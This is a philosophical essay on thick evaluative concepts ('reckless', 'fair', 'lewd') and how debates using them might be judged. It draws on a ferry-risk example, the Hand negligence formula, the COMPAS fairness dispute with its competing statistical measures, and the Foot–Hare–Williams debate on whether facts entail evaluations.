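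An embedded evaluation concerns something other than the act that the thick word describes. The judgement that Greek civilisation was worth preserving is about Greece, not the Spartans, so it has consequences outside the battle. Elstein and Hurka note that whatever made Greek civilisation worth preserving also made it worth promoting in peacetime. Bob can use this to test Alice in a debate. If she says that punctuality justified a 1% risk to four lives, he can ask whether the ferry company should also run its engines past their service date to avoid delays. She then has to agree or explain the difference.

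According to the analysis, the ordinary concept of courage does not settle whether the goal must really be good or whether it is enough that the person believes it is, provided they are not to blame for the belief. The ferry case raises a similar question if the burst appendix turns out to be indigestion. A captain who relied on a nurse's examination seems to have a better defence than one who took the word of a man in the bar. But saying so requires judging how carefully a person ought to check before risking other people's lives, which is a further value judgement inside "reckless".

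### Courage as an expansion of "true"

Brent Kyle published a different kind of separabilist account in 2020. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as starting from sentences that leave something unsaid. "Chuck is ready" can mean that Chuck is ready for work or ready to party, depending on the context. Kyle holds that thick concepts are thin concepts expanded in this way. "Kind" is roughly good-[to-someone-as-an-end], and "courageous" is roughly true-[to-a-good-cause-despite-risk].

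The encyclopedia objects that many reckless acts also fit this sketch of courage. Suppose the captain puts to sea in a hurricane to take a child with a broken wrist to hospital. He is true to a good cause and acts despite risk. But the wrist could wait until morning, and he will probably drown everyone aboard. The sketch requires a good cause, but it doesn't require the cause to be good enough to justify the risk.

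Kyle could expand the concept to something like true-[to-a-cause-that-is-worth-the-risk]. He offers his formulas only as rough approximations, so one that fits badly does not refute the general view. But this expansion adds the same comparison that Elstein and Hurka build into their analysis. If he instead excludes the hurricane case by requiring that the person not take the risk recklessly, he defines courage in terms of recklessness, which is what he needed to distinguish it from.

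### What goes in the descriptive slot

Inseparabilists doubt that anyone can complete these analyses. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Edward Harcourt and Alan Thomas argued in 2013 that it is far from clear what should replace D in Christine Tappolet's analysis of "courageous", which uses Burton's formula with "admirable" in place of "good". "Sticking to one's guns" won't do, because stubborn people do that too. Adding that it must be the kind courageous people show would make the analysis circular.

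Harcourt and Thomas think that "brutal" is related to "bad" as "red" is to "coloured". Everything red is coloured, but nothing except redness itself can be added to "coloured" to get "red". Simon Kirchin argues similarly in a 2017 book that thick concepts are unitary and just as evaluative as thin ones, only more specific. According to a review in *Mind*, *Thick Evaluation, by Simon Kirchin*, he claims that his view makes better sense of thick concepts, but not that he has a knockdown argument for it.

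Separabilists usually reply that an analysis may exist even if nobody can state it, since English may lack the words. This is a fair defence of a theory about meaning, but it is less help to debaters, who have to use existing words.

Elstein and Hurka consider two more careful objections, both of which accept that thick concepts have an evaluation embedded in them. According to one, we can't tell whether a goal is good in the way that matters to courage until we know which acts are courageous, so the thick judgement comes first. They reply that "good" would then need a separate meaning for each virtue, and someone could know that a goal was worth dying for but have no idea whether it was worth pursuing despite distractions. Their reply also seems right about the ferry, since people can decide whether a patient's life is worth a 1% risk to four others without first deciding whether the trip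 is reckless.

The other objection, which is harder to dismiss, is that it may take a further evaluation to decide whether an act was reckless, even when everyone agrees that the goal was worth the risk. The captain may have sailed for the patient's sake but left the life jackets on the quay, or failed to ask about a lifeboat that could have arrived in forty minutes. Elstein and Hurka would say that the descriptive part of the analysis can remain partly unspecified, as they also propose for distributive justice, and that judgements about what is good or bad fill the gap. They then ask what evaluation could be left over. Nobody has named one that their analysis can't accommodate, although the list of features that make an act reckless is also unfinished, and the life jacket example suggests that it will be long.

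An inseparabilist can use much of this analysis without accepting the theory behind it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that both camps can say that courage requires a cause good enough to justify the risk. They disagree about whether that requirement is part of the concept or only follows from it. A debater can decide what to argue about next without settling that question.

### How the law divides the question

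Courts have to apply "reckless" whether or not philosophers can analyse it. The Model Penal Code, a model statute that the American Law Institute completed in 1962 and many US states have drawn on, defines acting recklessly as consciously disregarding a "substantial and unjustifiable risk". Disregarding the risk must also be a "gross deviation" from how a law-abiding person would behave in that situation, given the purpose of the actor's conduct and what the actor knew.

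Suppose the ferry sinks on the timetable trip, the passenger drowns, and a prosecutor charges the captain. Whether he consciously disregarded the risk is a question of fact, and evidence that he had opened a weather warning would help to answer it. Whether the risk was "substantial" is partly a matter of measurement, but the Code gives no figure. A 1% chance of drowning four people may be substantial when a 1% chance of soaking them is not. "Unjustifiable" puts a value judgement inside the definition. A surgeon who knows that an operation has a 30% chance of killing the patient takes a substantial risk, but the risk is justified if the patient will otherwise die. "Gross deviation" requires another value judgement, about how far the captain fell below an acceptable standard, because the criminal law does not treat every unjustified risk as reckless.

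Even when everyone agrees about the waves, the warning, the timetable and the definition of recklessness, someone still has to decide whether the facts meet that definition. Lawyers call this a mixed question of law and fact. In an American jury trial, the judge explains the definition, and the jury both finds the facts and applies the definition to them. Appeal courts generally defer to the trial court about what happened and decide points of law afresh. How far they defer on a mixed question depends on whether answering it mainly involves weighing evidence or working out what the rule requires. The law can't make "unjustifiable" measurable, but it does determine who decides whether a risk was unjustifiable and who may overrule them.

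American negligence law has a formula that looks more like arithmetic. Negligence is carelessness, and unlike recklessness it doesn't require the person to have been aware of the risk. Judge Learned Hand stated the formula in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. Let B be the burden of taking a precaution, P the probability of an accident without it, and L the loss if the accident happens. Leaving out the precaution is careless if

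B < P × L.

The precaution for the ferry is to stay in port. Suppose the company pays the island council a $50,000 penalty for each scheduled crossing it misses, and the loss of the boat and the people aboard is valued at $10 million. With a 1% chance of that loss, P × L is $100,000. The penalty is less than this, so it was careless to sail.

The penalty is written in a contract. The probability is an estimate from accident records and wave data, and experts may disagree about it, but better data should bring them closer together. Of the $10 million loss, $2 million is the value of the boat, which a broker can confirm. The other $8 million comes from valuing each of the four people aboard at $2 million, which no broker can confirm. The verdict depends on that valuation and changes at $750,000 per life. At $500,000 per life, for example, the total loss falls to $4 million and P × L to $40,000,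 which is below the penalty, so the same trip is no longer careless.

For the rescue trip, the burden of staying in port is mostly the danger to the patient. Suppose she has a 50% chance of dying if she waits until morning and will almost certainly live if a surgeon operates tonight. At $2 million per life, the burden of keeping her on the island is $1 million.

| Value placed on a life | P × L, both trips | Burden of cancelling the timetable trip | Burden of cancelling the rescue |
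|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million | $100,000 | $50,000 (careless to sail) | $1 million (not careless) |
| $500,000 | $40,000 | $50,000 (not careless) | $250,000 (not careless) |

A judge who is unsure how much money a life is worth can still be confident about whether the rescue was reckless, because lives are at stake on both sides of the comparison and the answer hardly depends on that figure. The timetable trip sets lives against money, so the answer there depends heavily on the figure, and she knows she would have to settle it before ruling.

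The formula also contains value judgements. It treats a 1% chance of losing $10 million as no worse than a certain loss of $100,000, although a company that could not survive the larger loss would gladly pay more than $100,000 to avoid the risk. It also leaves out who gains and who loses. The company avoids the penalty by sailing, while the deckhands may drown. Someone who thinks this matters could accept every number in the calculation and still reject the result.

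### What a debate would gain

Suppose the separabilists are right and their analysis of "reckless" is roughly correct. Alice, who says that the timetable trip was reckless, could then offer five leaves:

1. The trip carried a 1% chance of drowning four people.
2. The captain knew this.
3. He sailed to keep to the timetable.
4. No other purpose was served by sailing that evening.
5. Keeping to the timetable did not justify a 1% chance of drowning four people.

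The judge can check the first four against records and witnesses. The fifth passes the restatement test because it describes what was wrong with the trip without the word "reckless". It fails the outsider test because a judge who put punctuality above human life would answer it differently, however good the records were.

This improves on the debate about solitary confinement, where the value judgement was hidden in the combining rule, because here it has its own leaf. If Bob denies that the trip was reckless, Alice can ask him which leaf he rejects, and he can't present a disagreement about how much punctuality matters as a doubt about how high the waves were. He can still argue that the five leaves don't add up to recklessness, or that Alice has left something out, such as the life jackets, but he has to say what is missing.

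Alice could split the fifth leaf further. She might claim that a missed crossing does the islanders very little harm, and that preventing so little harm does not justify a serious risk to the crew. The first claim is partly empirical, since Bob can ask how many islanders missed appointments or shifts. The second is another value judgement. Even if Elstein and Hurka can reduce every thick term to descriptions and thin terms, a debate split according to their analysis will still have leaves that contain "good" or "bad".

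Those questions may be harder for a judge to delegate. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Bernard Williams's view that people can usefully take advice on whether a thick term applies but not on whether a thin one does. Someone may learn from a friend that his plan is cowardly, but few people would accept that abortion is wrong merely because an ethics professor had concluded it was. If Williams is right, a judge who knows little about the sea might do better to ask an experienced harbour master whether the captain was reckless than whether the trip was worth the risk. The harbour master's answer would draw on years of seeing which risks sailors accept and which they condemn. But it would also bring his values into the debate without showing where they came in, and Bob could at least use the analysis to work out where to look for them.

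How much the judge needs such help depends on the case. Almost nobody thinks that a punctual ferry is worth a one-in-a-hundred chance of four deaths, so even judges who disagree about much else will rarely disagree about the fifth leaf. In the case of the priest and the dying man, Alice and Bob could agree within a few minutes on the waves, the captain's knowledge and his purpose. The judge would still have to decide what the last rites are worth, and records of the voyage would not help her do that.

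## Fair and its competing statistical definitions

Nobody has yet written a purely descriptive definition of "cruel" that fits every case, but researchers have written dozens of definitions of "fair", at least for predictions about people. *I think this is fair* (Luo, Nakao and colleagues, 2025) cites a count of 109 measures, more than twenty of them widely used. A person could check many of them by counting people and dividing, whatever their views about justice. But the same prediction can be fair by one measure and unfair by another, as happened with COMPAS, a risk score that US courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend.

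### The figures on each side

In 2016 reporters at ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, obtained COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida, which used them mainly to decide whom to hold in jail before trial. The scores run from 1 to 10, and 1 to 4 counts as low. In *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, Larson, Mattu and colleagues (2016) treated everyone who scored 5 or more as flagged. They searched public records for new arrests within two years and counted these as reoffending.

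Three rates summarise the results. The false positive rate is the share of non-reoffenders whom the score flagged. The false negative rate is the share of reoffenders who had a low score. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who reoffended.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| Did not reoffend, flagged | 805 | 349 |
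| Reoffended, low score | 532 | 461 |
| Reoffended, flagged | 1,369 | 505 |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) told the public in *Machine Bias* that the software was biased against black people. They relied on its error rates. Among people who did not reoffend, the score flagged black defendants nearly twice as often as white ones. Among people who did reoffend, it failed to flag white defendants far more often than black ones.

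Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS and is now part of equivant, analysed the same data. In *Response to ProPublica*, published under equivant's name, the company "unequivocally rejects" the conclusion of racial bias. As Chouldechova (2017) explains in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, the company argued that the right test was predictive parity, which requires the positive predictive value to be the same in each group. COMPAS roughly meets this test, with values of 63% for black defendants and 59% for white defendants. The company also claimed that the score was equally accurate for both groups. This is consistent with the reporters' own finding that COMPAS correctly ranked pairs of defendants by risk about 62% of the time in each group.

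Both sides counted the same mistakes. COMPAS flagged 805 black defendants who did not reoffend. The reporters divided that number by all 1,795 black defendants who did not reoffend, which gives 45%. Northpointe's test divides it by all 2,174 black defendants COMPAS flagged, which gives 37%, a little less than the 41% for white defendants.

### Why the measures conflict

No adjustment to COMPAS could have satisfied everyone, because the two groups had different base rates of reoffending. In these data, 51% of black defendants reoffended, compared with 39% of white defendants.

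Suppose a score is used to predict reoffending in two groups of 2,000 people, with base rates of 50% and 20%. In both groups, it has a positive predictive value of 80% and a false negative rate of 30%. In the first group, 1,000 people reoffend, and the score correctly flags 700 of them. For those 700 to make up 80% of everyone flagged, the score must also flag 175 of the 1,000 people who do not reoffend, which is a false positive rate of 17.5%. In the second group, 400 people reoffend and the score correctly flags 280, so it must wrongly flag 70 of the 1,600 people who do not reoffend, which is a false positive rate of about 4.4%.

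Chouldechova puts this in a single identity. Write p for the base rate, PPV for the positive predictive value, and FPR and FNR for the false positive and false negative rates. Then

FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × (1−FNR).

The last factor is the share of reoffenders whom the score catches. The middle one is the number of wrong flags for each correct flag, which is one to four when PPV is 80%. The first is the number of reoffenders for each person who does not reoffend. For the two groups this gives

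1 × 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.175 and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.04375.

If PPV and FNR are the same in both groups, only the first factor differs, so the false positive rates must differ too.

A designer could insist on equal false positive rates, but she would have to accept a worse result on another measure. She could wrongly flag 280 people in the second group instead of 70, which would raises its false positive rate to 17.5%, but then only half the flags in that group would be correct. Or she could lower the first group's false positive rate to 4.4% and keep its PPV at 80%, but then the score would flag only 175 of that group's 1,000 reoffenders.

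The same arithmetic explains much of the gap in false positive rates in Broward County. If COMPAS's predictive value and false negative rate for white defendants had matched those for black defendants, its false positive rate for white defendants would still have been only 27%, compared with 45% for black defendants.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result about three conditions on scores that give each person a probability instead of a flag. The first, calibration, requires that 30% of the people in each group with a score of 0.3 reoffend, and likewise for every other score. The second requires people who reoffend to have the same average score in both groups, and the third requires the same for people who do not reoffend.

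Call those two averages x and y. If the score is calibrated, the average score over a whole group equals its base rate, so p = px + (1−p)y, which rearranges to y = (1−x) × p/(1−p). If x is 0.7, then y has to be 0.3 in a group with a base rate of 50% and 0.075 in a group with a base rate of 20%. The two groups can share both averages only if their base rates are equal or the score never makes a mistake, so that x is 1 and y is 0. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or the score is nearly perfect. The theorem also applies to human officials who estimate risk without software.

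### A debate in which every leaf is true

Suppose Alice argues that COMPAS was unfair to black defendants and Bob argues that it was not. Alice offers the false positive and false negative rates as leaves, and Bob offers the predictive values. The judge checks both sets of figures against the table and finds that they are all correct.

Each can also state a value premise without using the word "fair". Alice says it is bad to expose people who will not reoffend to a greater risk of jail in one group than in another. As Kleinberg and colleagues observe, the people with the higher scores have done nothing to warrant them. Bob says it is bad for the same flag to mean different things for different groups. An official deciding today can't know who will reoffend. If a flag were right 80% of the time for one group and 50% for the other, she would have a reason to treat flagged people differently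 by race.

So both definitions pass the outsider test, and both value premises pass the restatement test. The debaters disagree about the matching test, that is, about which definition identifies the fair scores.

Requiring both measures doesn't help, because when base rates differ, every useful but imperfect score would count as unfair, and so would every official who estimates risk by judgement. Requiring only one of the two is too easy to satisfy. A county that flagged three people in ten from each group by lottery would have equal error rates, although the flags would be useless to an official. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) imagines a company telling a court that it has mathematically proven its algorithm fair. The proof might be correct, but the algorithm meets only one of the three main definitions of fairness. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They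 Harm* (2026) warns that studies reporting a single measure can hide the trade-off that matters most to the people using the system.

According to *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026), no finite checklist of criteria can certify that a model is fair. The paper still allows for approximate fairness, but the further apart the groups' base rates are, the more fairness a designer has to give up to keep the same predictive power.

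Even if the debaters agreed on one definition, they would have to say how to measure departures from it. When Larson and colleagues repeated their analysis counting only scores of 8 or more as flagged, the false positive rates fell to 16% for black defendants and 5% for white ones. The difference between the rates shrank from about 21 percentage points to 11, but their ratio grew from about 2 to about 3. Bob could say that the higher cutoff made the score fairer, Alice could say that it made the score less fair, and both could cite the same rates. *No-Free-Fairness* (2026) prefers the ratio, because a difference can hide disproportionate harm when the risks are low. This reason for choosing the ratio depends on caring about proportion.

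The base rates are less secure than the other claims, because the reporters could count arrests but not crimes. If police arrest black people more often for the same conduct, part of the gap between 51% and 39% comes from policing, and some of the "correct" flags predicted police attention more than crime. Alice could challenge the base rates for this reason, and better evidence about policing would help answer her. That evidence might narrow the conflict between the measures, but it wouldn't settle which one the judge should prefer if any difference in base rates remained.

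### Good-making properties left blank

Besides their analysis of courage, which has an evaluation embedded in it, Elstein and Hurka offer another pattern for thick concepts that fits this dispute. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, their analysis is that to call something "distributively just" is to say that it is good, that it has certain properties as a distribution, and that those properties make any distribution that has them good. The analysis doesn't name the properties, so someone who knows what the words mean still has to know what makes a distribution good to tell which distributions are just.

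COMPAS distributed mistakes, and therefore time in jail, among defendants. On this analysis, Alice and Bob can mean the same thing by "fair" but disagree about what makes a distribution good. Alice thinks it is equal error rates, and Bob thinks it is equal predictive value. A dictionary can't resolve their disagreement, and neither can the table of results, because it shows which properties the distribution of flags has but not which of them are good.

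Only properties of a distribution as a distribution can fill the blank. If Bob argued that COMPAS prevented more crime than any rival score, that might be an excellent reason to use it, but it would concern the total amount of crime, not how the score's mistakes were distributed. The judge could set that argument aside as an answer to a different question.

"Fair" also covers more than "distributively just". Luo and colleagues distinguish fair outcomes from fair procedures and from fair treatment of people in person. A defendant may think it unfair that a court jailed him because of a number nobody would explain to him. He would have the same complaint if the error rates were identical for every group, because it isn't about distribution. Elstein and Hurka could widen the blank for "fair" to include properties of procedures, but the wider the blank, the less the analysis helps a debater decide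 what to put in it.

### One contested concept or several

Alice and Bob might instead be using one word for two ideas. *Essentially Contested Concepts* (Gallie, 1956) begins with disputes without this problem. If two people disagree about whether a picture is painted in oils or tempera, they still agree about how to use "oils", and they can examine the paint. Gallie thought that people can't assume this kind of agreement for some concepts, including art and social justice. He called these concepts essentially contested, meaning that disputes about their proper use are reasonable even though no general rule could end them.

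People use such a concept to evaluate something complex, which they can describe differently depending on which parts they think most important. The concept stays open to revision as circumstances change, and each side knows that others contest its use. Two further conditions help to distinguish one contested concept from several that share a name. The parties must recognise a common exemplar, a case that anchors the meaning for all of them, and their competition must help to develop the concept.

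"Fair", as people apply it to risk scores, easily meets most of these conditions, but the one requiring an exemplar is harder to meet. A score that never erred is a candidate, since it would satisfy both the reporters' measure and Northpointe's, which conflict only when mistakes are unavoidable. But someone who thinks it wrong to jail people for what they have not yet done would not regard even that score as a model of fairness. A more modest exemplar might be two defendants who differ only in race getting the same score. Both sides could accept this, although it helps little in comparing groups whose members differ in many other ways.

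There is also evidence that "fair" expresses several concepts. *This Thing Called Fairness* (2019) describes how computer scientists, lawyers, social scientists and philosophers use the word "fairness" differently. *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2017) concludes that "fairness" in research on algorithms is best understood as a placeholder for various considerations about equality.

One way to test whether Alice and Bob's dispute is merely verbal is to ban the word "fair". If they could speak only of "equal error rates" and "equal predictive value", a merely verbal dispute would end, just as an argument about whether banks are muddy ends when someone mentions rivers. But Alice and Bob would agree on every figure and still disagree about whether the county should jail people based on the score. Their dispute is therefore about more than a word. This doesn't quite show that they share a concept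 of fairness, since people with different concepts can also disagree about what to do.

The choice between these views affects how a debate should start. If "fair" is a placeholder, whoever sets the question should say which consideration it stands for, or ask about each separately. This would stop a debater from switching definitions mid-debate. If "fair" is one contested concept, replacing it with a single measure settles the debate in one side's favor before it begins. On either view, someone has to judge how much each kind of equality matters.

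### Whether the context can settle the choice

Many researchers think the setting can guide that judgement. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025) holds that what is fair in one scenario may be unfair in another, so developers should choose measures to suit the application. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021) reports that several researchers also stress the social context. Other thick words seem to depend on context too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, what counts as "generous" may depend on whether money, time or emotional support is relevant.

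Context can rule some measures out. Under a rule of thumb from US employment law, it is evidence of discrimination if a protected group's selection rate is below four-fifths of the most favoured group's rate. In Broward County, 41% of black defendants and 65% of white defendants had low scores, a ratio of 0.63, so COMPAS would fail this test. Chouldechova thinks such a standard is well suited to hiring and admissions but hard to justify for predictions of reoffending.

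How a score is used also determines whom its mistakes harm. Chouldechova considers a policy that gives flagged people the maximum penalty and everyone else the minimum. Among people who do not reoffend, the gap between two groups' average penalties equals the difference between the maximum and minimum penalties multiplied by the difference in the groups' false positive rates. If a flag added 100 days in jail, then at the COMPAS rates, black defendants who did not reoffend would spend about 21 more days there on average than white defendants who did not. But some agencies use risk scores to decide who gets help to stay out of trouble. There the harmful mistake is to miss someone who needs help, and with the same COMPAS figures white defendants would have the stronger complaint, because the score missed 48% of white defendants who reoffended and 28% of black defendants who did.

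Alice can use this to decide which error rate to worry about in a given setting, but the judge can't use it to decide whether error rates matter more than predictive value. The reporters and Northpointe were arguing about the same score for the same defendants in the same county, so a difference in context can't explain their disagreement.

Luo and colleagues tested which fairness measures people choose when the setting is fixed. They asked 26 people with no expertise in AI to assess a model that rates applicants for credit, using a standard set of 1,000 German credit records. Participants chose which features to protect, such as gender or age, then picked a measure for each from eight options or described their own, and decided how much inequality to allow. Only six used the same measure for every feature. Nobody chose demographic parity, which requires equal rates of favourable decisions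 and is popular with experts. Participants were often stricter than experts. For age, they allowed an average deviation of 6% on the most popular measure, while common standards allow 10% or 20%.

The results partly support the appeal to context, since most participants chose a measure to suit the feature. But for gender alone, in one lending scenario, they chose seven different measures. Some wanted to combine several, though the researchers point out that many measures are mathematically incompatible. The software couldn't calculate combinations, so participants couldn't use it to check whether theirs were possible. The study was small, and participants might have agreed more if they had had to argue with one another or face the trade-offs. Still, it gives little reason to expect that describing the setting in more detail would lead every judge to the same definition.

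*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) lists what people must consider when choosing a measure: the interests of those affected, their values, what they perceive as fair, and the law. These considerations can conflict, and how people express them influences which measure they choose. This matters in a debate, where Alice will describe a man jailed for a crime he was never going to commit, and Bob will describe an official whose flags mean different things for black and white defendants.

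*Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2021) responds to the conflict by proposing a change of method from formal fairness, which compares an algorithm's outputs with a mathematical standard, to substantive fairness. A reformer who took this view might ask why a flag should lead to jail at all. If the county instead sent every flagged defendant a text message reminding him of his court date, the false positive rates would still be 45% and 23%, but the only consequence of a wrong flag would be that message.

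## Lewd, and judges who reject the values behind a word

Everyone in the dispute over COMPAS was willing to use the word "fair", but many people won't use "lewd" because they reject the view of sex behind it. A judge who is one of them may have to decide a debate about whether a performance was lewd. How she should answer depends partly on an old argument about a milder word, "rude".

### From offence to rudeness

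In *Moral Arguments* (1958), Philippa Foot attacked the idea that any moral argument may break down, leaving two people who agree on all the facts with nothing more to say to each other. She thought Hare's account had this result, because if a moral conclusion always needs a value premise, anyone who dislikes the conclusion can deny the premise. Nobody describes arguments about the shape of the earth this way. If a man heard all the evidence and then asked why he should believe that the earth was round, people would want to know what he had found wrong with the evidence.

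Foot's counterexample is "rude". People use the word to condemn mildly, but they can't apply it to just anything. On her account, behaviour is rude when it causes offence by indicating lack of respect. Keeping a hat on in someone else's house indicates this by convention, while shoving someone out of the way indicates it without any convention. Suppose someone grants that a guest caused this kind of offence but denies that the guest was rude. Foot would ask him what sort of behaviour is rude. If he answers that it is rude to walk slowly up to a front door, he is talking about something other than rudeness, not expressing an unusual view of it. He could scold children for walking slowly, but he couldn't apologise for his own "rudeness", because he would have to admit that it had offended nobody.

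Foot concludes that nobody can consistently accept "this caused offence by indicating lack of respect" and deny "this was rude". If she is right, a fact can entail an evaluation without a value premise, which Hume's argument rules out. This would also help a debater a great deal, because the combining rule for "rude" would come from the word's meaning and the judge would only have to find out who took offence and why.

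The premise is less plainly factual than it looks. Eklund (2011), in *What are Thick Concepts?*, asks whether "causes offence" means that someone actually takes offence or that someone would be justified in taking it. Suppose a duke takes offence because a waiter looks him in the eye, and the look does show that the waiter feels no special respect for dukes. If actual offence is enough, the waiter was rude, which many people would deny. If the offence has to be justified, the judge must decide how much respect a waiter owes a duke. *On Eklund on Foot* argues that Foot's notion of the descriptive is ambiguous, so she may have meant something more complicated than a bare fact. Eklund's objection doesn't depend on this point. He thinks someone could describe a single piece of behaviour in enough detail that anyone who knew the word would call it rude, even if nobody can write the general rule.

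### The same steps with "lewd"

Eklund's main objection applies the argument to a word whose values many people reject:

1. The performance was an overt sexual display.
2. So it was lewd.
3. So it was bad in a certain way.

A theatre critic can agree that a performance was an overt sexual display and still recommend the show without contradicting herself. She couldn't do this if the meanings of the words guaranteed both steps, because anyone who accepted the description would then have to condemn the performance. Eklund admits that "overt sexual display" is only a rough description of what people call lewd, but a better description would lead to the same problem.

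Hare had made this objection in 1963 using an ethnic slur. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his argument was that "kraut" expresses contempt, so if "he is a native of Germany" entailed "he is a kraut", anyone who knew a man was born in Germany would have to despise him. Hare thought that people who don't share the contempt use the neutral word "German", and that "rude" could have a neutral counterpart too. The example of "lewd" avoids the question of whether slurs work like thick terms.

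Philosophers call a thick concept objectionable if people ought to reject the values it embodies, but they disagree about which concepts those are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that atheists are likely to regard "blasphemous" as objectionable, and that a laissez-faire capitalist who sees nothing bad in selfishness may feel the same about "selfish". Väyrynen recalls that Oscar Wilde was willing to call a certain story "disgusting" and "horrible" but not blasphemous, because that was "not a word of mine". Väyrynen thinks that someone could refuse to use almost any thick concept in this way.

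But refusing to use a word doesn't make a claim false. A prune is still a prune even if someone hates the word and insists on saying "dried plum". Both encyclopedias use this comparison to question whether Hare has refuted Foot. Foot herself mentioned prunes to make nearly the opposite point. She thought refusing to say "rude" was different, because the word belongs to a whole practice of praising and blaming, which a man might reject. A dispute with him over someone's manners would never start, so it couldn't break down.

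Eklund replies that her argument still fails despite this concession. If the fact entails that the act was rude, and therefore bad, a man who won't say so is only declining to state a truth. Eklund thinks the argument fails for "lewd" because it would imply that sexual display is bad whether or not anything is wrong with it.

The theatre critic therefore has to reject one of the two steps. She could deny that the show was lewd, on the grounds that nothing is. Eklund points out that the philosopher Allan Gibbard's account allows this, because it counts an act as lewd only if it warrants a particular feeling of outraged shock. If no sexual display ever warrants that feeling, no act is lewd. Or she could grant that the show was lewd and deny that this made it bad. Eklund prefers this answer, since he finds it hard to think of the most flagrant examples and still say that nothing is lewd. He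 explains the appeal of Foot's argument by suggesting that anyone who understands a thick word treats both steps as the default, even though one of them may be false. If so, a judge may find it natural to move from "sexual display" to "lewd" to "bad" simply because she understands the word "lewd", even if the performance was not bad.

### Knowledge in an unreflective society

Bernard Williams thought philosophers were wrong to look for two parts in such words. In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), he says that words like "treachery", "brutality" and "courage" seem to express "a union of fact and value". Treachery is world-guided, because whether a man committed it depends on how he behaved, and action-guiding, because it usually gives people a reason to stop trusting him. Hare thought that "ought" could express the evaluative part of every such word. Williams objects that theorists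 like Hare brought the distinction between fact and value to language rather than finding it there. He also thinks their analysis hides a difference between societies where people discuss their lives mainly in terms of what one ought to do and societies where people talk about treachery and courage.

To show the difference, Williams imagined a "hypertraditional society", whose members are as alike as possible and hardly ever reflect on their customs. They have thick concepts but no thin ones. Gibbard invented the word "gopa" as a term of praise in such a society. Suppose the villagers call a young man gopa when he waits for his elders to eat. They can see who was gopa at dinner, tell each other about it, and correct someone who missed it. Williams held that what they say can be true and that they can know it, even though they have no word for "good" and so have never asked whether it is good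 to be gopa.

An anthropologist who comes to live in the village can learn to use the word. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Williams thought she would at least have to "grasp imaginatively" what the villagers see in being gopa. McDowell's outsider can't do this, but the anthropologist can, without sharing the villagers' values. She may think hungry people should eat first, whatever their age, and still predict correctly whom the villagers will praise. But on Williams's view she can't translate what they say, because English has no word for the concept. She can say in English that waiting for one's elders isn't good, but this doesn't contradict the villagers, who never said it was.

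Suppose one of the villagers starts to wonder whether age entitles anyone to eat first. Williams thought that concepts like "good" come from this kind of reflection, in which people ask whether a practice is the right way to go on. He also thought such reflection tends to displace traditional concepts. The villager knew yesterday that his brother had been gopa at dinner. If he loses the concept, he can no longer have that thought, so he no longer knows it, although he has learned nothing new about the dinner. This is how, in Williams's words, "reflection can destroy knowledge". According to the Internet Encyclopedia, this could happen even if the villager concluded that the custom was a good one.

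The most direct objection is that someone who rejects the values behind a word might keep the concept and drop the evaluation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people who lose a traditional conviction may put the old concept to a new use or stop using it because it no longer suits their outlook. A man who has left a strict church can still tell which songs his sister would find lewd, and he remembers that a show he once walked out of was lewd. He may even complain, like the speaker in an example of Simon Blackburn's that Eklund discusses, that last year's carnival wasn't lewd enough. If he has kept the concept, he has also kept the knowledge, and condemning things was never essential to the concept. Williams could answer that the man now has only the anthropologist's understanding of the word. Deciding between these views requires knowing what it takes to have or lose a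 concept, and the Stanford Encyclopedia notes that Williams's view on this is not entirely clear.

Some philosophers also object that nobody can understand a thick concept without already understanding thin ones. If "gopa" means good in a certain way, the villagers had the concept of goodness all along, and they could conclude that the custom is good or bad without losing anything. The anthropologist could also tell them that they were wrong to call waiting for one's elders gopa, because if it isn't good, it isn't gopa either. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that Williams rejected this view but gave no argument against it.

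Williams thought that scientists might come to agree because of how things are, and that people might come to agree about ethics too, but for some other reason. So he did not think that what the villagers know is objective in the way that science might be. McDowell and Putnam replied that science also depends on a point of view, so ethics is not unusual in depending on one.

### One dance, three judges

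At a festival, a dancer performing in the town square strips to a bikini and mimes sex with a chair. The council has promised the festival a grant if none of its performances are lewd. Alice says this one was lewd, and Bob says it wasn't. A video shows the whole act.

Three people might judge the debate. Carol belongs to a congregation that thinks public sexual display is shameful, and she agrees. Dan grew up in the same congregation but left, and sees nothing wrong with sexual display in front of willing adults. Erin has never understood why anyone would object to sexual display, and she knows "lewd" only from a list of twenty past rulings. All three can watch the video and say what the dancer took off, what she mimed and whether children were in the square.

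Carol can answer Alice's question in the sense in which Alice asked it, and she considers more than how much the dancer is wearing. If Bob argues that the dancer was mocking a perfume advertisement on the bus shelter behind her, Carol can consider whether a parody of a seductive dance is itself lewd, because she knows what she objects to in the original. She is less able to judge whether that objection is sound. Bob can ask her what is bad about public sexual display, and Alice has to answer this in her value premise without using the word "lewd" if the premise is to pass the restatement test. But this is the kind of reflection Williams described, and a judge who has never thought about the question before may end the debate with different values or with little use for the word.

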